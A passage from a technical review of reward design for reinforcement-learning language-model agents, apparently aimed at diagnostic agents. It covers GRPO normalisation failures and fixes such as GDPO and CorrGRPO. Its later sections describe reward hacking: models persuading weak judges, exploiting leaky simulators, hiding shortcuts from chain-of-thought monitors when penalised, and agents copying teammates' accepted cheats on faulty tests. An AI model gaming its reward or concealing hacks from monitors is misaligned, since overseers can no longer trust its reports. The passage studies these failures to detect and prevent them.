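with λ normally set to 0.1. Over a whole game these rewards telescope to λ times the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy. The total is therefore never more than 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the invariance theorem does not cover it, because this potential depends on the agent's own predictions.

In an all-fail group, the score of rollout i is a constant plus λsᵢ − pᵢ, where sᵢ is the prediction reward before weighting and pᵢ is the penalty for invalid commands. If the prediction part varies much more than the penalty, the advantage is approximately

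(λsᵢ − λ mean(s)) / (λ std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s).

The weight λ cancels out only when λ × std(s) is much larger than both the spread of the penalty and the constant 10⁻⁶ that the software adds to the denominator. With a small enough λ, the penalty would dominate and the prediction reward would lose its influence, so the result does not mean that every non-zero weight is equally dangerous.

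Before running the experiment, Wang registered a prediction that agents trained at three different weights would behave alike. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, which succeeded in 49.5% of games without the prediction reward.

| λ | Advantages in all-fail groups reached | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

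Every run collapsed. Training had made the agents predictable, and an agent can most easily predict its surroundings by staying in one place. When Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent, it visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for an agent that had not collapsed. The collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and almost never typed an invalid command. The "dark room" in the paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise would not just sit in the dark.

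This process reinforces itself as the agent succeeds less often, because more groups fail completely and the prediction reward then controls more of the training. In the runs where Wang measured the share of all-fail groups, it rose to 100% and stayed there. By then the agent predicted perfectly, so the prediction reward no longer changed its behaviour, and it had no successes to learn from.

### What prevented the collapse

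Wang then changed one thing at a time. The last column comes from a larger test of the finished agents on 140 games.

| Training | Success at the end of training | Success on 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Same, but all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Same, but no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
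| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Without the division, the advantage is the score minus the group mean, so a small reward stays small. This change prevented the collapse completely. The prediction reward still didn't help, since the agent without it did at least as well. Dropping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but it discarded 23% to 77% of the training samples at each step.

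The division had to be removed early. When Wang removed it and trained a collapsed agent for 50 more steps, the agent won no games in any of the 11 evaluations. Gradually lowering λ to zero worked only if λ reached zero before the decline began.

Results with other training algorithms suggest the same cause. Agents did not collapse under proximal policy optimization, which does not use the group's standard deviation, or under REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They did collapse under a GRPO variant that uses finer groups but still divides by the group's standard deviation.

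The problem can also arise without all-fail groups. In an easy version of WebShop, a simulated online shop with graded scores, the prediction reward cut the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. Wang attributes the drop to the graded scores differing too little within each group to outweigh the prediction reward.

As a control, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same spread. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not collapse, presumably because it could not earn random rewards by changing its behaviour. This result is especially relevant to noisy judges because it shows that magnified noise can do serious damage even if the agent cannot exploit it.

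### How far does Wang's result carry over?

The algebra applies to any reward, but the size of the effect depends on the software. In Wang's software, each step is a separate sample, and the standard deviation covers all the steps of all four rollouts, up to 200 samples. The largest possible advantage among n samples is (n − 1)/√n, which is about 14 for 200 samples and 1.5 for four. With one score per rollout and groups of four, advantages could therefore never reach ±7. The limit on the total reward gave no protection because the algorithm normalised the individual steps, not their sum.

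Most runs used groups of four. Success fell to zero at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of 16, so larger groups did not reliably protect against collapse.

Wang's single-author study covers one family of models and one kind of prediction reward, and most variants had only one training run. Wang did not record how much of the spread in all-fail groups came from predictions and how much from invalid commands. The evidence against the prediction reward comes from a comparison with agents that had the same penalty but no prediction reward, and did not deteriorate. The difference was large enough to make this comparison convincing.

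A relevance reward may be less dangerous than a prediction reward, because an agent must order tests to match a documented list but can predict well by doing nothing. Without an entropy bonus, Hsu and colleagues' agent showed a milder version of the same tendency by ordering generic panels, but their test rewards still improved accuracy.

### Normalising each part separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues compared with GRPO in their experiment on priorities, changes the order of the calculation. It normalises each part within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them:

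A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

It then normalises these sums across the whole batch, so that adding more parts does not make the updates larger.

Their example has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first, but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, before the batch step. Liu and colleagues argue that a rollout that satisfies both requirements should produce a stronger update than one that satisfies only one. (These figures divide by n − 1 when computing the variance.)

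They also describe three rollouts that each score a total of 1, two from the first reward and one from the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They say GDPO would not, but with equal weights it also gives zero, because each rollout's two normalised scores are opposites and cancel.

For tool calling, each call received a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs.

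| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

In the mathematics experiments, which used rewards for correct answers and for short ones, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was clearest with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model scored 29.4% on the AIME competition with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its responses were too long with GDPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO roughly preserved its accuracy but did not improve it. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.9% with GDPO and 54.6% with GRPO, both well below its 63.7% before training. GRPO was slightly ahead on some of the other benchmarks for the larger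 models, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is a little too strong.

### Magnifying a part that barely varies

GDPO brings each reward's actual influence closer to its written weight. In the mixed group of four patients' workups, a weight of 0.5 gives the tests half as much influence as the diagnosis, where GRPO gave them 4%. GDPO does this by scaling F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.40 to the same spread as the scores for right and wrong diagnoses. At a weight of 1, the correct rollout with an F1 of 0.30 would get 1 − 1.39 = −0.39, and the wrong one with an F1 of 0.40 would get +0.39, so the update would discourage a correct diagnosis because of a 0.10 difference in F1.

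Wang tested a version of this idea on the prediction reward, normalising it separately and limiting its contribution to λ. The agents did not collapse, but in two training runs they won 27.9% and 32.1% of games, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching agents without the reward. The reward contributed about 0.07, compared with 0.10 in the healthy agent trained without the division, so Wang blames the stretching rather than the size of the contribution. Without the division, the reward's contribution shrinks as the differences between rollouts shrink, but separate normalisation keeps it constant.

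A designer who subtracts 0.03 from the reward for each question has used that weight to set how much utility a question must add, so two rollouts with equal total rewards should count equally. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), who use separate normalisation to train image-captioning models, prove in *BalCapRL* that GRPO's advantage depends on a rollout's rewards only through their total, but they regard this as a defect.

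Under GDPO, the value of saving a turn relative to getting the diagnosis right changes from group to group. In a group where half the diagnoses are right and the rollouts last 3, 4, 4 and 5 turns, a weight of 0.1 on turns makes saving one turn worth 7% as much as getting the diagnosis right. If the rollouts last 2, 6, 10 and 14 turns, saving one is worth about 1%. GDPO suits a designer who wants each part of the reward to have a fixed share of the influence, but not one who has already decided how much each turn should count relative to a correct diagnosis.

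### CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the variance of a sum. For two parts, it is

Var(R₁ + R₂) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) + 2 Cov(R₁, R₂).

When two rewards rise and fall together, their positive covariance increases GRPO's denominator and shrinks the update. Hu and colleagues consider this useful because it stops two rewards for nearly the same thing from counting twice. However, a reward with large values dominates the calculation. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the variance although it is almost unrelated to the other two.

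CorrGRPO leaves the top of the fraction alone and replaces the covariances underneath with correlations, which do not depend on scale:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / √(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix).

The denominator is √2 for two uncorrelated reward parts and 2 for two identical ones. A part that does not vary has no effect. The method multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it keeps the relative weights of the parts and changes only how much each group counts.

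In an all-fail group where only the tests differ, the denominator is 1, so dividing has no effect and the weight no longer cancels. The table gives the advantage of the rollout with an F1 of 0.40, whose diagnosis is wrong in both groups.

| Method | Mixed group, weight 0.5 | All-fail group, weight 0.5 | All-fail group, weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.98 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| GRPO without the division | −0.48 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
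| GDPO before the batch step | −0.31 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| CorrGRPO | −0.82 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |

GDPO also preserves the weight in the all-fail group, provided other groups in the batch contain successes. If every group fails and only one part of the reward varies, batch normalisation cancels the weight again.

CorrGRPO was better than GRPO in most comparisons. In coding, where the reward had seven parts, it raised the average share of solved problems on four benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on model size. The largest model averaged 51.5% with CorrGRPO, compared with 47.3% with GRPO and 48.9% with GDPO. In tool calling, scores on the API-Bank benchmark rose by 1.1 to 3.9 points. On the test set taken from the training data, the gains were one to three more correct examples out of 71.

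The third task was to finish a user's job while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool results. On Agent Security Bench, a combined score for usefulness and resistance to these instructions rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Hu and colleagues did not report how much results varied across training runs, and they compared CorrGRPO with GDPO only on coding. More importantly, they did not test GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. That version and CorrGRPO treat many groups almost identically, so some of CorrGRPO's advantage may come from removing the standard deviation and have little to do with correlations.

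The formula could also produce very large advantages when agents are penalised for each turn. Suppose the two correct rollouts in a group take five turns, the two wrong ones take three, and each turn carries a penalty of 0.03. Correctness and the turn reward are then perfectly negatively correlated, so the correlations add up to zero and leave only a tiny constant in the denominator. In the published code, the advantages are about ±470, compared with ±1 under GRPO. A perfect negative correlation should be uncommon in large groups, but a single case could outweigh the rest of the batch. A minimum value for the denominator would prevent this.

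### When does removing the standard deviation help?

Removing the division step from normalisation reduced the influence of a small reward in both Wang's agents and Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model. This fixed the failure in Wang's agents, because their small reward was harmful. The tool-calling model needed its small reward to learn the format, and without the division it could not produce any correctly formatted responses.

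The tool-calling scores show how this could happen. If two of four calls are perfect and two are completely wrong, their correctness scores are 3, 3, −3 and −3, and the advantages without the division are ±3. If the calls differ only in format, the advantages are ±0.5. GRPO, which keeps the division, gives advantages of ±1 in both cases. Removing the division therefore makes format six times weaker relative to correctness. The untrained model also got the format right less than 5% of the time, so it was hard to discover. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training and did not test whether a larger weight on format would have fixed it.

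The tasks and model sizes also differ. ALFWorld games last up to 50 steps and give no partial credit, so often every attempt in a group fails. The tool-calling task scores single responses on a graded scale, so more groups contain useful differences in correctness. Liu and colleagues removed the division only for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while Wang removed it for a 4-billion-parameter one.

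CorrGRPO's tool-calling runs suggest that the format failure is not inevitable. They used training data from the same source, a similar reward and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When only the format varies, CorrGRPO divides by 1, which has no effect, yet all three models learned to make correct tool calls. Larger models may need less help with the format.

For a diagnostic agent, removing the division would keep a small turn penalty small when every rollout chooses the same action. It would also leave a small relevance reward with almost no effect in all-fail groups, where the agent has nothing else to learn from. A designer who removes the division may therefore need a larger relevance weight, and can check whether this is so by logging the spread of each weighted part of the reward separately for mixed and all-fail groups. Wang's software received the parts separately and could have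 logged their spreads, but it saved only their batch averages.

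## Reward hacking and unintended shortcuts

Even when a reward's weights are sensible, an agent may find a way to earn part of the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. The term covers at least three different failures, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose three diagnostic agents all earn high rewards on patients with abdominal pain. The first orders a "complete blood count" and then a "full blood count", and the software gives credit for both although they are the same test. The second sends every patient home untested, because only 2% have an emergency and the utility table assigns a missed emergency 0 instead of a large negative number. The third rules out appendicitis whenever neutrophils are normal, because every appendicitis patient in the simulator has a high count, although some real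 patients with appendicitis have a normal one.

| Failure | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The grader makes an error (the double blood count) | A careful regrade of the same rollouts lowers the score | Correct the grader |
| The reward has the wrong values (the missed emergencies) | A regrade confirms the score, but physicians prefer rollouts that score lower | Change the utilities, weights or conditions |
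| A habit works only in training (the normal neutrophils) | The agent deserves its score in training, but the score drops with other patients or another simulator | Vary the training cases and simulators |

A stricter utility table would not correct an agent's reliance on the simulator, nor would more varied patients stop an agent from sending everyone home.

Some bad behaviour is none of these. Murphy and Saenz's diagnostics agents asked too few questions because training had missed the better policy.

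### Points for calls and formatting

A reward for each tool call is easy to exploit. If every successful call earned 0.25 points, an agent with a limit of 12 calls could repeat one database search and collect 3 points. The fault would lie in the reward values, since the software would count the calls correctly. When Xie and colleagues rewarded search agents for calls that ran without an error, the agents were much less accurate than those rewarded only for outcomes.

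In *ProtAgent*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a reward with several protections against reward hacking. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about proteins, such as which reactions an enzyme speeds up. The agent can search for similar proteins, scan for known structural units and query databases. It has four steps, including the answer.

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
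| First successful use of a relevant tool | +0.25 |
| Repeated action | −0.30 |
| Irrelevant tool | −0.10 |
| Malformed call | −0.20 |
| Response cut off at the length limit | −1.50 |

With at most three tool calls, the bonus adds up to 0.75 points, while matching the reference annotation earns up to 2. The bonus still gives the agent some reason to try another relevant tool when it already has the answer.

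The answer also earns points for its format. Putting it in the required block adds 0.15 to the annotation score, weighted 2, and giving it the right structure adds 0.30 to a score weighted 0.5. An agent could therefore earn 2 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 without running any tool. To prevent this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues subtract 0.45 if no tool has run.

This guard leaves other loopholes open. The reward gives credit for words that signal reasoning, whether or not a tool has run. The annotation score uses word-level recall, so extra words never lower it, and the agent could exploit this by padding its answers. The evaluation also uses recall, so it would not reveal the padding. The trained agent gave 1.7 database identifiers per answer, compared with 0.5 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. The difference could reflect better evidence, padding or both.

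Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not test the reward with individual parts removed, so the effect of the guard is unknown. They did test ways of distributing the rewards among the actions. Suppose an agent makes a useful search (+0.25), repeats it (−0.30) and then gives an answer (+3.00). If every action receives the total, each gets 2.95. If each action receives its own reward plus all later ones, they get 2.95, 2.70 and 3.00, so the repeated search receives the least.

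Over three training runs, agents trained with these separate returns answered 61.4% of questions successfully, compared with 42.7% for agents trained with a single total. This gap is much larger than in ProMed's similar comparison. One likely reason is that ProtAgent's reward includes penalties for specific mistakes, which are most useful when the update applies them to the action that caused the mistake.

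Removing an agent's tools is a simple way to check whether it makes calls that don't help it succeed. Without tools, the trained agent's success rate fell from 61.0% to 25.5%, so most of its calls were probably useful. But on questions about regions of a protein with no fixed shape, it fell only from 84.0% to 73.0%, which suggests the calls helped little there.

### Answers revealed before the reasoning

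An agent can also commit to an answer first and treat the required reasoning as a formality. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied this in single responses to medical exam questions. They told two 3-billion-parameter models to put their reasoning in one marked block and the letter of their answer in another. Sometimes the models wrote only the answer in the reasoning block, or put their reasoning in front of it. The reward was

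R = B − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structure.

B is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. To calculate P_answer, software compares the reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold, P_answer equals the similarity. At a similarity of 0.8, a correct answer given too early still earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. P_structure is a fixed penalty for writing too much before the reasoning block.

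The table shows how often the trained models broke these rules.

| Model and questions | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, same exam | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, other health questions | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, same exam | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, other health questions | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen2.5. Llama's improvement did not carry over to other questions, where its accuracy also fell from 20% to 15%.

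These rates come from the same detector that set the penalties, so they would also fall if a model learned to state its answer early in words unlike those on the list. The detector could also penalise sound reasoning that ends with "the answer is B". A separate test suggests that early answers were rare even without the penalties, when the detector found them in at most 1% of responses. Too much text before the reasoning was more common, and the penalties reduced it from 13% of responses to 2%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the penalties improve formatting than that they prevent early answers.

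Independent checks added little evidence about the effect of the penalties. Two language models scored the penalised Llama model's responses for reward hacking, but their scores had zero correlation. Fifteen people preferred its responses to those of the untrained model, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

With a multi-turn agent, the software can check actions instead of wording. ProtAgent's guard checks whether a tool has run, and Murphy and Saenz's audit for premature commitment checks which findings the agent has. An agent cannot pass either check by rephrasing its answer, but it can satisfy ProtAgent's guard with a single pointless tool call.

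### Simulators and case summaries that give away the diagnosis

Qiu and colleagues gave their simulator the final diagnosis so that its test results would fit the disease. The simulator could then reveal the diagnosis in the results, and the agent could learn to pick up hints that real results would not contain.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured this risk using records of 27,489 emergency admissions. They trained statistical classifiers to recognise diagnoses from real laboratory results, then applied them to simulated ones. Telling a simulator the diagnosis raised the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues' simulator kept about 72% of the diagnostic signal in real results, and general-purpose models prompted to act as simulators kept 16% to 32%.

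This is reassuring about laboratory tests, but Zhu and colleagues did not audit imaging reports. If a simulator has been given the diagnosis of appendicitis, its output can hint at that diagnosis far more easily in a written CT report than in a neutrophil count.

An agent can also learn bad habits from a simulator that makes patients too typical. One 32-billion-parameter simulator, given the patient's history and diagnosis, replaced 61% of the unexpectedly normal results in the real records with the abnormal results typical of the disease. Given only the patient's sex and main complaint, it replaced 39%. An agent trained on such patients could learn to rule out appendicitis after a normal white blood cell count.

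In an exploratory analysis of 175 cases where laboratory tests matter most, an agent of the same size included the right diagnosis in its top five more often with this simulator than with real results, by 8 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few cases, but it suggests the third kind of failure, a habit that works only in training.

The opening description of the patient was a much larger leak. Developers often write it from a discharge summary, whose author already knew the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues gave four language models different descriptions of the same patients and asked them to choose from 50 groups of diagnoses without ordering tests.

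| Description | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed from information available on arrival | 25.4% |
| Summary written in the style of Qiu and colleagues' cases | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The gap reappeared in a second group of patients. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not reduce it, because other words, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut, still revealed them. The gap is an upper limit on the leak, because some of the extra information may be legitimate: a doctor would have asked the patient about symptoms on arrival, and the records do not preserve that conversation.

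Six agents that could order tests also did better with the summaries, by 7.2 percentage points on average, though their ranking barely changed. Zhu and colleagues did not train agents on these descriptions, but training on them with a turn penalty would probably encourage agents to stop earlier than they should with real patients, because further tests add less to the expected reward when the opening text makes a correct guess more likely.

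*GraphDx* (2026) gives its simulated patient a detailed medical profile and tells it never to reveal the true diagnosis directly. Such an instruction may fail if training rewards the agent for finding questions that make the simulator reveal the diagnosis anyway. Lai and colleagues worried about a related problem, patients who disclose everything at once, and used a judge to score how well the simulator followed its instructions.

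Withholding the diagnosis and test results from the simulated patient is safer. In *ClinVerse* (2026), the simulator that talks to the agent has only what a patient could report, and a separate simulator holds the rest. This prevents the simulated patient from naming the disease, but the opening description of the case can still give it away. To avoid that, Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information recorded when the patient arrived.

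### Answers that persuade the judge

A judge without access to the correct answer can only assess whether a solution looks right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) tested what happens when such a judge's approval is the only reward. Wang used GRPO to train two small models on school mathematics problems. Each judge read the problem and the proposed solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The table shows results on held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

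| Trained model | Source of reward | Judge accepts | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | OLMo judge, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen judge, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen judge, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen judge, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5 billion | True answer | not applicable | 61% → 65% |

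In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Most of the errors were like this one and appeared in fluent solutions.

For the larger model, the last row suggests that the judge caused the problem, since the same training improved accuracy when the reward used the true answer. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward, so the judge does not explain its failure to learn. However, the smaller model's accuracy fell sharply with the weaker judges.

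Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer of the new wrong answers, but size alone did not make a judge reliable. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 21% under a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge but stayed at 33% under the Qwen judge of the same size. A designer should therefore test the specific judge on wrong answers before training, and give it the correct answer whenever one exists.

That advice helps with final diagnoses but less with relevance, because there is rarely a single correct question to ask a patient. Even a judge that has the right answer can reward poor answers, as Hua and colleagues' judge did when it accepted vague diagnoses. Hsu and colleagues' lookalike tests exploited a similarity score in much the same way.

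Models do not learn to exploit every loophole during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge that accepted any unboxed answer, right or wrong. In one experiment, the model began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 unboxed answers had earned the reward. Another model produced only five in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. Developers should therefore check warm-up transcripts for shortcuts, since reinforcement learning may strengthen one that appears in even a few of them.

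### When a penalty hides the shortcut

The usual response to a new shortcut is to add a penalty for it. This can work if the software detects the shortcut directly, as when ProtAgent loses points for repeating a call. But if the penalty depends on what the model writes, the model can avoid it by writing something else.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often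 at the end as at the start.

If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end. Those not openly discussed rose from 11 to 46, while those openly discussed fell only from 89 to 80. Counting suspicious words would have suggested a large improvement even though shortcuts were increasing.

Suppose a GRPO group has three rollouts on a task that is too hard to pass honestly. The first makes an honest attempt and earns 0. The second takes a shortcut, discloses it, and earns 0.5, which is a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5. The third takes the same shortcut without disclosing it and earns 1. Their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the update encourages the undisclosed shortcut and discourages the honest attempt. A larger penalty would lower the second rollout's reward, but the third would still earn the highest reward.

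Such penalties can sometimes help. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) found that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward could improve agents when training applied little optimisation pressure. Under stronger pressure, the agents kept hacking but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Penalising only a model's final actions can also teach it to hide reward hacking, according to research summarised in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

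It is therefore safer to fix the grader so that the shortcut earns nothing, and to leave the reasoning out of the reward so that people can still use it to find problems. Tarek and Beheshti's penalty for early answers and Lai and colleagues' judge, which scores reasoning at every turn, both put training pressure on the reasoning itself. Neither study tested whether its models learned to hide anything as a result.

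Keeping a model's reasoning from affecting its reward takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases where Anthropic accidentally failed to do this, and warns that such accidents make it harder to know how the resulting models behave.

### Accepted cheating spreads between agents

A shortcut can also spread without training if agents see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, based on six commercial models and two open ones. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could report the faulty test but were not allowed to write code just to pass it.

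In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced their spread but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

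Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments cover only programming, but they suggest being cautious about giving diagnostic agents a library of past successful cases. If a grader accepted a shortcut in one case, other agents may copy it, so removing the example is safer than labelling it as rejected.

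### Checks that reveal hacking

The score used to train an agent is a poor check for reward hacking. In Haosen Wang's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 91% of the small model's answers, but a comparison with the reference answers showed that only 25% were correct. Without reference answers, a designer can evaluate with a judge from another model family, though both judges may miss the same errors. If the judges disagree, someone has to find out which is right.

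Plotting each part of the reward separately can reveal a problem that is not visible in the total. For example, if the reward is C + F − 0.05n, where C is accuracy, F is relevance and n is the number of turns, the three terms can be plotted separately.

| | Accuracy | Relevance | Turns | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.70 |
| Later | 0.55 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.90 |

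The total reward has risen by 0.20, but the agent makes more wrong diagnoses. It may have learned to collect relevance points, or the reference list may include tests that earn reward but don't help. The plot doesn't show which explanation is right, but the designer can use it to choose which rollouts to read.

Another useful check is to hide the replies and see whether accuracy falls, as Zou and colleagues did. One of Zhu and colleagues' agents diagnosed 20.7% of cases correctly with real laboratory results and 19.6% with none, so using that agent to compare simulators could show little about leaks. Testing with a different simulator can expose habits that depend on the original simulator.

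Physicians or users should read complete rollouts. A random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including a shortcut that occurs in 5% of rollouts, but only a 40% chance if it occurs in 1%. Reviewers should also read the highest-scoring rollouts and those on which two judges disagree. They need to check the orders and results as well as the agent's explanation, because an agent that has learned to hide a shortcut will not mention it there.
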